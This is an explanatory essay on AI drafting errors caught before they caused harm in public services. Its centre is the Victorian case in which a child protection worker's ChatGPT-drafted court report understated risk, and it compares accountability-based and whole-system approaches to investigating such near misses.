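# Investigating AI Errors Caught Before They Cause Harm in Public Services

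## AI near misses and the Victorian child protection report

A near miss is an error that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because someone stopped it in time or because it ran its course without causing that harm. Airlines, and later hospitals, began collecting reports of near misses to learn from mistakes before the same mistakes hurt someone. Public service staff now use AI tools to draft court reports, summarise referrals and take notes, and some errors in those documents are found before anyone acts on them. Officials then have to decide how much effort to spend on an error that seems to have hurt nobody.

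In one such case, in 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft a report for a court that was deciding whether a young child needed protection. The draft understated the danger to the child. A lawyer noticed that something was wrong, and the department replaced the report. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator.

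### Near misses, incidents and hazards

A definition of a near miss already exists for child protection work. *Managing risk and minimising mistakes in services to children and families* (Bostock, Bairstow and colleagues, 2005), a study for Britain's Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), defines it as either a mistake that someone prevented or one that happened without serious harm to anyone.

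Social workers gave examples both of harm that someone prevented and of errors that by luck did no serious damage. In one case, a pregnant woman with mental health problems went missing before anyone had finished assessing the risk to her baby, and the system that should have alerted social services failed. Harm was prevented because a nurse happened to see a missing-person note on a hospital noticeboard and made the link. In another case, professionals had overlooked how much support a new mother with learning disabilities needed, and she shook her baby within hours of leaving hospital. Nobody had corrected the error in time, but by luck the baby was unhurt. The difference matters to an investigator because, when someone prevented the harm, the investigation can explain who noticed the error and how, whereas an error that simply did no serious damage may never have been caught.

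Because the definition rules out only "serious" harm, an event that caused lesser harm can still count as a near miss. Bostock and colleagues warned that families may feel damaged by events that social workers class as harmless. The word "could" sets no threshold of likelihood, so a very large number of ordinary slips might qualify. The study counted it as a failure both when a worker left a child in danger and when a worker wrongly judged a safe family to be dangerous.

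A near miss is an event, while a hazard is a condition that makes harm more likely, whether or not anything has happened yet. *Investigating accidents and incidents*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes the same distinction between a near miss, which is an event with the potential to injure, and an "undesired circumstance", which is a set of conditions. Applied to AI, an office where staff paste case details into a public chatbot, with no rules on its use, is a hazard. A misjudged court report that someone withdraws in time is a near miss. If a court sent a child back to danger because of that report, it would be a harmful incident.

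Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether they include near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves the term for events that led to actual harm. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", a category that covers anything that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, including features of a system's design, training and operating context. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Anyone who counts AI incidents by the OECD's definition will leave out every near miss. The wider definition is more convenient for investigators because it treats harmful events and near misses as the same kind of event with different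 outcomes.

### How fluent text can misjudge a case

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The user types a request, known as a prompt, and the model uses those predictions to build a reply word by word. OpenAI has compared the process to auto-complete in search engines and phones. The process does not by itself check the reply against a family's file.

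The model has learned how a given kind of text usually reads. Accounts of a family's strengths are usually full of praise, and they usually treat a child's toys as a good sign. That is right for nearly every home, but in a rare case a toy is evidence of something else, and the same sentence is badly wrong. A practitioner who knows the family keeps that fact in mind throughout the report. A model may give it too little weight, or may never have received it because the person typing left it out.

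People usually call false output from a language model "hallucination", which suggests invention. Misjudgement of this sort is harder to spot because each detail in the sentence may be true. The toy exists and may well suit the child's age, so someone who checked the facts against the file would find nothing to correct.

Polished prose also makes errors harder to catch. OVIC warned that inaccurate replies can look convincing and authoritative, so users overlook the mistakes. The Victorian worker said they used ChatGPT partly to present work more professionally, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs. This removes the roughness that would let a manager see that the notes still need work.

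OVIC also wrote that such tools do not reason or understand context as people do. It was judging the tools of 2023 and 2024, and acknowledged that advances might change the risk. But a better model would not solve the whole problem, because it still could not use facts that the worker never typed in.

### From the interim orders to the replaced report

Child Protection, a service within Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, learned that the parents of a young child faced charges relating to sexual offences, but not offences against the child. Within days, staff investigated, concluded that the child was at unacceptable risk and applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The child was already out of the home when the worker used ChatGPT for the disputed report.

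The court still had to decide the long-term arrangement, and it needed a Protection Application Report to do so. In this report, the worker sets out the family's history, the concerns, the family's "strengths and protective factors", an assessment of risk and a recommendation. The court uses the report to decide whether the child needs protection and, if so, which order to make. Orders range from a formal undertaking to the court, through family reunification, to long-term care.

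Around September 2023 the worker, whom OVIC calls CPW1, drafted this report with ChatGPT. The team manager reviewed it and signed it off, and it went to the Children's Court. The department told the regulator in December 2023, which HCAMag's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH* mistakenly gives as the drafting date. The difference matters a little because the department issued its guidance on generative AI to all staff on 25 October 2023, after the report was drafted.

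One of the department's lawyers read the report about a week after it reached the court, on the day of a further hearing. The language was odd and the risk assessment seemed inadequate, so the lawyer suspected ChatGPT and told the responsible Child Protection office, where staff interviewed the worker and colleagues. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and said they had removed names and checked the output. The department did not accept the denial. It arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one, told the people affected and, in December 2023, notified OVIC.

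OVIC opened a formal investigation in March 2024. It found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, and ordered it to ban such tools in child protection work. OVIC also concluded that the faults in the report had not changed any decision by Child Protection or the court in the child's case. The mother, the father and the carer described feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI.

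### The doll

The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. In its worst passage, it later cited the same doll as a notable strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys", which showed their efforts to support the child's development.

The department's own analysis, which it gave to OVIC, found that the passage portrayed the adults too positively and reduced sexually deviant and violent behaviour to "alleged misconduct". The department accepted that such writing could make the harm look less severe than it was, and so lead Child Protection to intervene too weakly to stop it. Other parts of the report had American spellings, strangely ornate sentences and a few sentences that made no sense. In places the report's analysis was too simple and understated the possible long-term effects on the child.

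Both statements about the doll were in the same document, so a reader who remembered the first on reaching the second could see that they conflicted without checking the case file. The worker said they edited ChatGPT's text so that it was relevant and made sense, but they left the conflict in, and the manager signed the document.

The worker's admission is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT had a part in the report than the doll passage is. OVIC treated the passage as evidence that a machine had written it, reasoning that nobody could reasonably expect such analysis from a human practitioner. That argument is weaker than it looks, because when senior staff later reviewed other files from the same team, they often could not tell whether poor content came from ChatGPT or from poor practice.

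How the error arose is less certain. OVIC inferred that the worker had entered details of the case into ChatGPT and that the tool had failed to take their context into account. This is plausible, but if the worker really did remove sensitive details before typing, the father's use of the doll may have been among them. ChatGPT would then have had no information suggesting that the doll was anything but a toy. The remedy would depend on whether the tool misinterpreted this detail or never received it.

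The department could not see the worker's prompts, which might have settled how the worker had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT stores questions and replies in the user's account, which an employer cannot open even when staff log in on the employer's computers. Browsing logs record visits to the site but not what the user typed. OVIC therefore relied on circumstantial evidence to decide whether the worker had entered personal information. Names appeared often in the passages that bore signs of ChatGPT, and the worker, who wanted to save time, was unlikely to have removed every name and restored it later. Colleagues had also seen the worker type clients' names into the tool during a demonstration. OVIC found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal information.

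The worker, who could have told investigators more, resigned. OVIC notes that the resignation limited the department's dealings with the worker over the incident. Its report does not say that the department dismissed anyone.

### How far the use went

The worker said they had used ChatGPT regularly for about a month before the incident, for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. But colleagues said the worker's use had been well known in the team for three or four months, possibly longer, and that the worker had shown others how to use ChatGPT. No colleague admitted to using it.

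The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over twelve months. Senior child protection staff checked the files against the practice manual, looking for signs of ChatGPT and for weak risk assessments of any origin, because they had wider concerns about the unit's work. They mainly wanted to know whether any closed case needed reopening. In 100 cases, about one in eight, they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT in court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. That figure covers the whole unit, not just the one worker, as iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* correctly reported.

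The number could be too high or too low. The signs were matters of style and judgement, such as inflated praise, American spelling or unusual terms, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same document. They could have wrongly flagged a worker with a florid style, and they would have missed one who used ChatGPT carefully. One published sample praises a mother's "unwavering dedication". Another describes a filthy house in great detail, including pizza boxes, a "musty odor" and mildew on the bathroom walls, and a reader cannot tell which of those details the worker saw.

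According to the department's reviewers, none of the other cases had the same potential to distort the risk assessment as the report with the doll. OVIC agreed, but it based this on only nine examples, which the department provided when OVIC asked for a sample.

The only department-wide evidence of ChatGPT use came from logs. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of a workforce of around 7,000, opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. Some may have looked once while others used it daily, and the logs would not include anyone who used a private phone. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed those employees and asked for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, mentioning translation, finding resources, study, writing documents and a macro for Outlook, the email program. These replies are limited evidence because management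 had asked about safe use and was writing to people whose visits it had logged. OVIC concluded that the department did not know how its staff were using the tool.

The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records an exchange on 16 October 2024 in which the parliamentarian Georgie Crozier asked the minister for children, Lizzie Blandthorn, whether she could guarantee that the department had identified every child protection document that staff might have drafted with AI. Blandthorn gave no guarantee, but said that she had asked her department the same question and that it was carrying out OVIC's recommendations.

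### The department's letter

The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, responded to OVIC's final report on 18 September 2024. She accepted that a worker had used ChatGPT without authority, that the department should have done more, and that it had breached both privacy principles. She wrote that the department regarded the matter as "an isolated incident" and that the use of generative AI was "not prolific". She noted that no decision had changed for the child and that the wider review had found no affected decisions in the unit's other cases.

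McCannon's letter went further, saying that OVIC's report "did not find that any staff had used GenAI" for sensitive work matters. OVIC objected in its executive summary that the report "presents the opposite", because it had found that the worker used ChatGPT to generate content for a court report in a child protection case. OVIC is plainly right about this, and the worker's own admission supports it. The word "isolated" is more arguable. Nobody proved a second case with an error as grave as the one about the doll, so the evidence is consistent with the word if it refers to errors that serious. But the worker had admitted using ChatGPT for other documents, and the department's own reviewers had marked 100 cases as suspect, which suggests that the practice of drafting with ChatGPT was not isolated.

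The event is also hard to classify. The lawyer's intervention makes it a prevented error, but by then the court had had the report for about a week, so something had already gone wrong. The family's information had already been released to OpenAI and could not be recalled, so the disclosure was not a near miss. The OECD's definitions count a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as harm, so the disclosure would arguably be an AI incident and the misjudgment about the doll only a hazard, although both came from the same piece of drafting.

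Labels of this kind determine how much attention an error gets. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing's *Client Incident Management System* (2024), as revised in August 2026, defines a client incident as an event during service delivery that harmed a client or "is reasonably likely to cause serious harm". The policy has nineteen incident types, including death, neglect and medication error, but none specific to a faulty report or assessment. A misjudged court document that had not yet hurt the child would therefore probably have to be reported as "serious risk". The policy always ranks incidents of that type as "non-major impact" and requires a follow-up investigation or review only for major incidents, though service providers may still choose to look further.

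The Victorian error received far more scrutiny than that minimum because it involved a privacy breach and the department reported it to a regulator with powers to investigate. Many AI errors that someone catches in time will involve no privacy breach and will not be reported to such a regulator. Should a public body establish who was at fault in these cases, examine everything that let the error through, or reserve full inquiries for a few selected cases?

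## The case for holding workers and organisations to account

Supporters of accountability would first establish whether someone was at fault. A professional who signs a court report has a duty to check it, and signing without checking breaches that duty whether or not harm follows. Suppose two workers each submit an unread draft containing the same error. A lawyer catches the first worker's error, but nobody catches the second's, and a child returns to an unsafe home. Both workers were equally careless, so an employer that disciplined only the second would be punishing bad luck, and the first would learn that submitting unread drafts has no consequences.

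The signature matters because the people who depend on it cannot repeat the work. A judge in a child protection case has not visited the home, and parents who dispute an assessment need to know whose judgement they are disputing. By signing, a worker assures them that a qualified person weighed the evidence and can answer questions about it. A worker who signs a chatbot's assessment as their own gives that assurance falsely, even if the assessment is right.

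Sanctions are also meant to deter workers from skipping checks. A language model cuts the time it takes to write a report but not to check it, so a busy worker saves the most time by skipping the check. Most unchecked reports will hurt nobody, so if employers act only after harm, workers who skip the check will nearly always go unpunished. Supporters of accountability therefore want employers to penalise skipped checks whether or not they cause harm.

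OVIC, the Victorian privacy regulator, applies this reasoning to an invented near miss in its current guidance for public bodies, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). An employee has a public chatbot write a parole report, including the evaluation of risk, does no evaluation of their own and recommends that the prisoner stay in prison. A supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and wrong recommendation, redoes the analysis and rewrites the report. The prisoner loses nothing, but OVIC still counts breaches of at least four of the state's privacy principles. Three of the four concern where the prisoner's information went, and the other concerns accuracy. If the employee had used a secure internal tool, the accuracy breach might have been the only one.

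### What investigators would ask

Such an inquiry has to establish which rule applied, who knew about it, what the worker checked before signing, and how sure the investigators must be before they find against someone, none of which was simple in the Victorian case.

In September 2023 the department had no specific rule on generative AI, but it told OVIC that the worker had breached several general obligations in its Acceptable Use of Technology Policy. In May 2023 it had held three education sessions that mentioned the risks of generative AI. These were only for managers and leaders, whom the department expected to discuss the subject with their teams. The manager who signed the report may therefore have known more about the risks than the worker who drafted it. The worker said they had reviewed ChatGPT's text, but the contradictory passages about the doll are good evidence that they did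 not review it carefully.

OVIC settled the disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, or what was more likely than not. The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, pointed out in her reply that nobody could "definitively confirm" that the worker had typed personal information into ChatGPT. She was right, but an investigator who insisted on certainty would almost never establish what someone typed into a private account, so the lower standard is the only workable one for deciding whether an organisation must improve its controls. That standard is harder to justify for ending someone's career. English courts, by comparison, require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they punish anyone for contempt of court.

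### The duty to check in the English courts

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the leading English decision, the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, held that lawyers must check AI legal research against authoritative sources before relying on it, even when a colleague or client did the research. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators without needing to find that a false citation had changed any ruling.

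Sharp looked beyond the individual lawyer and wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough. She wrote that AI use needs "an appropriate degree of oversight" and a regulatory framework that upholds existing professional standards. *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), from the British legal education charity The Transparency Project, describes a family case in which that passage reappears. This case is much closer to the Victorian one.

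In *Cornwall County Council v M*, which Judge Flexman heard in Truro in September 2026, the council sought care orders for three siblings. The court had already found that the parents had subjected two of them, and an older sibling, to extensive physical abuse. The father wanted relatives abroad to bring the children up. An independent social worker, acting as an expert witness, assessed the parenting and the relatives who might take the children. Using such an expert adds delay and expense, and courts usually give the expert's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the council's own social workers.

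She submitted five assessments, some of them addenda. In the first she did not mention AI. In the second, answering questions, she said that she had used Microsoft's Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis, that she had reviewed her reports and that she took full responsibility for them. But her later reports contained Copilot's remarks to its user about its drafting. One was that a version was "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another was that the wording kept the tone balanced.

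The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or to correct grammar and spelling, which he called "a low risk use", and he noted that Copilot was a closed and secure tool. But he was concerned about the substance of the reports. The family courts' rules already require experts to account for any third party's part in compiling a report, and he reasoned that this could include an AI tool. He concluded that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and that he could not give her evidence considerable weight (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

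The stray remarks show that nobody read the final text carefully. They also suggest that Copilot did more than correct grammar, since a remark about surviving cross-examination concerns how persuasive the argument is. They do not show that the social worker's conclusions were wrong, but the judge could discount her evidence without deciding whether they were. This is an especially clear example of a court acting on conduct rather than harm. However, the decision also affected the children and the relatives she had assessed, who lost much of the benefit of an independent opinion that had already been paid for.

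Other misuse is deliberate. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson* (2026), in which a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". Such a statement tells the sentencing judge how a crime has affected the victim. The officer asked for one that would put the offence in the higher harm category, achieve the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The prosecution relied on the result at the sentencing hearing. The prompt is evidence of what the officer intended. Cases like this are the best reason for any inquiry to consider individual fault, because an investigator who assumed from the start that AI errors are honest mistakes made under pressure would misread them.

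### Declaring the use of AI

Courts can hold experts to account for AI-generated text only if they know about it, so recent guidance has focused on disclosure. *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*, by the law firm Kennedys, reports a November 2025 survey of expert witnesses in which 89 per cent of respondents thought that experts needed specific guidance on AI. At the time, the civil courts' rules on experts contained no such guidance. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, issued its own guidance in January 2026, and Judge Flexman discussed it in the Cornwall case.

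Some of the pressure on experts comes from the lawyers who instruct them. The Law Gazette reported that one solicitor had insisted on supplying an expert with an AI-written draft report. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called this "a gross breach of duty" by the solicitor. He was also troubled that 14 per cent of experts in a survey said they would accept instructions on those terms. An inquiry that looked only at the expert named on such a report would miss the solicitor who caused the problem.

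A formal rule may follow. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on the subject in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). By the end of October 2026 it had recommended that people declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts would have to declare AI use if it had produced or informed a significant part of their report. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, expects a declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate for it, and to name the tool in exceptional cases. She urged experts to start disclosing now, as So reports, and described the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment".

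A declaration would help a court to ask the right questions, but the Cornwall case shows its limits. The social worker disclosed that she had used Copilot, but her account of limited use did not fit the later reports. The Council's proposal also concerns civil claims, whereas family courts have their own rules, so Judge Flexman had to work from an older duty about third parties.

OVIC, the Victorian regulator, expects more than disclosure from public employees, including child protection workers. It expects public bodies to keep personal information out of publicly available AI tools and to make staff check the accuracy of any generated text before using it. It also tells them not to use these tools to formulate decisions or make assessments that may have consequences for individuals. In June 2026 it revised the guidance to clarify its expectations about decision-making.

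All this guidance depends on the person who signs being able to check, and sometimes they can't. Many English social workers now use AI tools to record and transcribe meetings, and a report on the practice warned of "significant risks" for family justice, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. According to The Transparency Project, the law reform charity JUSTICE found that nobody keeps the original audio and that the tools tend to fill gaps. A social worker who gives evidence months later may not recognise the written version of their own meeting. Blaming that worker for an inaccurate note would be unfair if the employer had deleted the only record they could have checked it against, or had chosen a tool that deleted it.

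### How the Victorian regulator judged the department

In Victoria, the regulator, OVIC, focused its inquiry on the employer from the beginning. It opened the inquiry because the information was so delicate and the rights at stake so important, and because the findings might educate other public bodies. Under the state's privacy law, OVIC can issue a compliance notice, a legally binding order, without showing that anyone was harmed. It can do so if an organisation has contravened a privacy principle, the contravention is serious, repeated or flagrant, and the organisation needs to take specified actions to comply.

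The two principles at issue both require an organisation to take "reasonable steps". The accuracy principle covers keeping the personal information it handles correct, complete and current, and the security principle covers protecting that information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, alteration or release. What counts as reasonable depends on the setting. OVIC considered the amount and sensitivity of the information, what could happen to people if it was wrong or got out, and how foreseeable those risks were. Child protection files contain some of the most sensitive information any government holds, and courts use it to decide whether children live with their parents. OVIC found that by September 2023 the department should have known what could go wrong if its staff used ChatGPT on such files.

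The department could, however, point to its technology policy, online courses on privacy, security and human rights, its statement of values, the public service code of conduct and the May sessions for managers. OVIC found these far from sufficient, because staff could not be expected to work out from such general material whether they were allowed to use a new type of tool, let alone how to use it properly. The department had no rule specific to such tools, gave ordinary staff no training on them and did not block access to the website.

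The test concerns what the department did beforehand, so the unchanged outcome of the child's case could not excuse its conduct. But OVIC did consider the effects of the incident, including the anxiety that the parents and carer described, when it decided that the breaches were serious. OVIC might have found it harder to call a breach serious if nobody had felt its effects.

OVIC then asked whether the department's controls had become good enough by 2024. In its October 2023 guidance, the department told staff not to enter client or case information into public AI tools or use them for child protection queries. OVIC thought the content broadly sound. But the department also told staff to conduct their own risk assessments, which weakened the prohibitions, and gave no real-life examples of good or bad use. It promoted the guidance mainly in newsletters and emails. A lunchtime session that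 month drew 550 staff but dealt mostly with phishing, and covered the risks and limitations of generative AI in a single bullet point. The department could block websites, but OVIC saw no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool. OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

### The six ordered actions

The compliance notice of 3 September 2024 contained six actions:

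1. Direct child protection staff not to use web-based or similar external AI text tools in their official duties, by 24 September 2024 (a week later than the original deadline, at the department's request).
2. Block fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026.
3. Scan regularly for new tools of the same kind over the same two years, so that the department could block those too.
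4. Prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot over the same period.
5. Notify OVIC as each of these measures took effect.
6. Report to OVIC on how well they were working, every six months from March 2025 to September 2026.

Failing to comply with such a notice is a criminal offence, and the maximum fine for an organisation is five times that for an individual. The department accepted the findings and committed to making "all reasonable efforts" to meet the deadlines. It could apply to have any of the second, third and fourth actions removed early if it provided what OVIC called "the highest standards of verifiable evidence" that other controls would work.

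The fourth action is hard to reconcile with the Cornwall judgment. Judge Flexman was reassured that Copilot is a closed tool, while OVIC kept Victorian child protection workers from using the version inside their employer's own software. They were dealing with different dangers. A closed tool largely prevents information from going to an outside company, but it does not prevent a misjudged risk assessment. McCannon accepted this in her reply, writing that even "secure and sanctioned" AI endangers data quality if people do not check its output sufficiently.

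The required blocks ended on 5 November 2026, and neither the notice nor OVIC's June 2026 guidance sets out a replacement. The notice gives no end date for the direction to staff. The privacy principles still apply, as does OVIC's general advice against putting personal information into public tools or using them for assessments. That advice doesn't cover enterprise tools, which OVIC addresses in separate guidance. Without an extension or a new notice, the department can again rely on policy and training, the approach OVIC judged inadequate for child protection in 2024. Better training and tools might now justify that, but the department would no longer have to prove it to OVIC first.

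### What accountability misses

Whether sanctions deter careless use is still unclear. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases with false citations that AI produced or may have produced. In February 2025 he knew of two or three. By October 2026, more than a year after the warnings in *Ayinde*, the list had reached 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The increase is weak evidence that sanctions fail to deter, because 64 per cent of the entries involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose, and only 18 per cent clearly involved lawyers. Some entries are only suspected or disputed, and Lee cautions that the figures do not establish comparative rates of error. Nobody knows how many documents lawyers now draft with AI, so careless use could have become rarer among them while the count went up. Sanctions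 may also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes.

The Victorian inquiry shows that accountability need not end with a scapegoat, as critics often object. OVIC made findings about the worker's actions but did not name the worker, and it addressed its notice to the department. When the department pointed to the worker's breaches of policy, OVIC replied in effect that an employer who gives no clear instructions cannot rely on general ones. An inquiry into compliance can therefore be strict about fault without focusing mainly on the person who made the mistake.

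OVIC was less thorough in hearing from the worker. It lists meetings with senior employees, analysis of documents and written answers from the department, but no interview with the worker. It knew of the worker's denial from the department's own interview, and rejected it. It then gave the department a chance to respond to the draft findings but, as far as its account shows, did not give the worker one. The worker had resigned by then and OVIC imposed no penalty on them, so the unfairness is limited. The loss of information may matter more, because only the worker could have explained what they typed, what they left out and why the draft seemed good enough to submit.

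A regulator can also examine only the duties in its own law. OVIC enforces privacy principles, so it treated a dangerous misjudgement about a child as a problem of inaccurate personal information, and its remedies concerned access to software. Blocking ChatGPT would not improve weak assessments that people wrote unaided, which also worried the department's reviewers. None of the six actions deals with the manager's review, which failed to stop the contradiction about the doll.

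## The case for investigating the whole system

Supporters of systems investigation would start with the manager's review in the Victorian case. An investigator could record that the manager missed the contradiction about the doll and stop there, but the department would then have nothing to change except the manager. It would learn more by finding out what managers in that unit normally checked before they signed, how many reports they handled in a week, and whether they could tell that a chatbot had written part of one. If most managers in the same position would have signed the report, replacing this one will not stop another bad report from being approved.

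Investigators who take a whole-system approach start from the mistake and try to explain why it happened. Child protection agencies in England have been moving towards this approach for about twenty years, mainly in their reviews of deaths and serious injuries.

### Serious case reviews and what replaced them

English agencies used to hold a serious case review when a child had died or suffered serious harm and they knew or suspected abuse or neglect. Under the 2005 rules, as Bostock and colleagues describe them, the case also had to raise concern about how agencies had worked together. A committee of local agencies ran the review. Usually each agency went through its own files and interviewed its own staff, and an overview report then combined these accounts and made recommendations.

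The Children and Social Work Act 2017 led to a new system of child safeguarding practice reviews. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026), statutory guidance from England's Department for Education (DfE), sets out the current rules. A council that learns of a serious incident has five working days to notify a national panel. The council, the police and the local NHS body then have 15 working days to submit a rapid review. In it, they gather the facts they can easily establish, take any urgent action and decide whether they would learn more from a full local review. If they commission one, they should publish it within six months. The panel can also commission a national review.

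Under the guidance, reviewers also need to be able to understand practice from the viewpoint of those who were there at the time, without hindsight. Practitioners should be able to contribute without fear of blame for what they did in good faith, and the final report must analyse any "systemic or underlying reasons" for what people did or failed to do. Southwark Council's *Child Safeguarding Practice Reviews (CSPRs)*, which explains the 2023 edition to local staff, states more bluntly that the reviews "are not conducted to hold individuals, organisations or agencies to account".

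The threshold is still death or serious harm, so an AI error that someone catches in time would normally fall outside the system. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026) does now include expectations for learning from incidents that do not meet the criteria for notification, according to the official summary of changes. But the Department for Education acknowledges in *Serious incident notifications* that councils do not notify every incident that meets the criteria. Notifications rose in 2026, and the department cannot tell whether serious incidents increased or councils reported more of them. If agencies sometimes fail to report serious harm, they are unlikely to be thorough about errors that harmed nobody.

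The system may change again. The government plans further changes to the guidance, according to Safeguarding Network's *Improving help and child protection revised framework*. In June 2026 the children's commissioner for England demanded that ministers open a national child protection authority immediately (Eichler, 2026, *Government urged to create child protection authority 'today'*).

### From who erred to why it made sense

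Social work took the search for underlying reasons from research on industrial accidents and, later, from health care. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes and lapses of people doing the work, from latent failures, which managers, designers and policy-makers introduce earlier and which may stay hidden for years. He compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which move as conditions change, and an accident happens when they line up. In Victoria, the error passed through holes in two safeguards, the worker's editing and the manager's sign-off, before the lawyer caught it while reading.

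Safeguards can fail together, although the Swiss cheese model suggests that they fail separately. Polished prose can make an AI draft look finished to both the worker and the manager, so both may miss the same error.

Investigators can use Reason's terms and still end up listing people's mistakes. In a field guide for investigators, Dekker (2017) describes an "old view", which he also calls the Bad Apple Theory, in which investigators explain a failure by looking for "inaccurate assessments, wrong decisions and bad judgments". In the view he prefers, an investigator tries to reconstruct what the person could see, what they were trying to achieve and what else they had to attend to, until the action makes sense. The investigator can still find that the action was wrong. If it makes no sense even after a thorough reconstruction, the investigator has reason to suspect incompetence or bad faith.

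Eileen Munro applied similar thinking to child protection. Her article *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work* (1996) analysed 45 inquiry reports and found that 42 per cent did not criticise the social workers. The inquiries accepted that a child's death does not prove anyone incompetent, since professionals can only judge the evidence they have. But she also found one persistent error. Social workers were slow to revise their judgements, so misjudgements that were unavoidable at first survived as the evidence against them grew. Psychologists have found the same habit in people generally, so an employer can't eliminate it by dismissing staff. A supervisor whose job includes challenging settled opinions might do more good.

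In 2008 SCIE, the British social care institute, published a method of case review, called Learning Together, which Munro helped to write. In outline, its steps are:

1. Choose a case, and form a review team from several agencies.
2. Identify the staff who took part in the case, and explain to them what the review is for.
3. Read the relevant records, and talk to each person individually about how the case looked at the time.
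4. Combine their accounts into a narrative that preserves the differences between them.
5. Pick out the episodes that did most to shape the case, and list what contributed to each, including what went well.
6. Take the analysis back to the same staff so that they can correct it.
7. Look for patterns that are likely to affect other families, and make recommendations about those.

The individual conversations matter most, because files seldom record what a worker took for granted. When reviewers look for wider patterns, they also consider how workers and their tools affect each other. In 2008 the tools were assessment forms and case databases, but a chatbot belongs in the same category. Reviewers can use the method even when no child has died, and after a near miss they may find it easier to avoid hindsight because they have no tragedy to explain.

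In June 2010, the government asked Munro to review the whole child protection system. Her interim report of February 2011, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, noted the criticism that serious case reviews failed to identify or explain what had contributed to poor practice. Munro had also received evidence that evaluations of the reviews by Ofsted, the inspectorate, had distorted reviewers' priorities and inhibited learning, and she recommended that Ofsted stop evaluating them. She was then considering the systems approach used in health care, which her final report recommended. Under the 2026 guidance, agencies should still take account of the principles of that approach when they choose a method.

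Munro's interim report also describes the risk of responding to errors with more rules. The core guidance on how agencies should work together had become 55 times longer than in 1974, partly because officials had mixed professional advice with legal requirements. Munro thought so many rules might secure a minimum standard but held back the development of expertise and drove staff away.

### The near misses that social workers described

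This experience comes mainly from cases in which a child suffered serious harm. In 2004 Bostock and colleagues made the first attempt to collect data on near misses in children's services, for their 2005 SCIE study. They interviewed 62 social workers, managers and allied professionals in eight local authorities in England and Wales. They also spoke to 25 young people who were in care or had recently left it, and to 13 parents.

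The researchers expected suspicion, and early interviews persuaded them that single visits would not win enough trust. They planned instead to spend three weeks with each of three social work teams, spread over three months, and asked to sit in on meetings where staff made decisions. They promised confidentiality unless a child was at risk. Even so, the response rate was only 68 per cent in one London borough, compared with 82 per cent overall, and one person refused for fear of "saying the wrong thing".

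The staff described 60 near misses and 15 cases of death or serious harm. In one near miss, a mother's new boyfriend made a good impression on a social worker by admitting to past offences, including burglary. The social worker remained sceptical and looked him up in the case database, where someone had left a warning about a man who might be the same person. She rang the mother, said she was completing a family tree, and asked for everybody's date of birth. The boyfriend had served 15 years for rape and the indecent assault of a child. The error would have gone unnoticed if the social worker had trusted her first impression or if nobody had written the earlier warning.

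Bostock and colleagues state that frontline staff described two thirds of the examples, but they give the count as 48 of 56, which is 86 per cent. They left out four examples from a group interview because they did not know the speakers' jobs. In their breakdown by job, social workers, students, team leaders and team managers account for 43 of the 56, or 77 per cent. On any of these counts, most of the examples came from people close to the work, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

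Senior and quality assurance managers supplied only seven examples, and they knew about nearly all of them because an outside agency had raised the matter, usually as a complaint. This is limited evidence from a small study, but it suggests that near misses rarely reach the people who could change staffing, rules or software unless someone outside complains. In the Victorian case, which is partly similar, the lawyer worked for the department but not in the child protection team, where colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for months.

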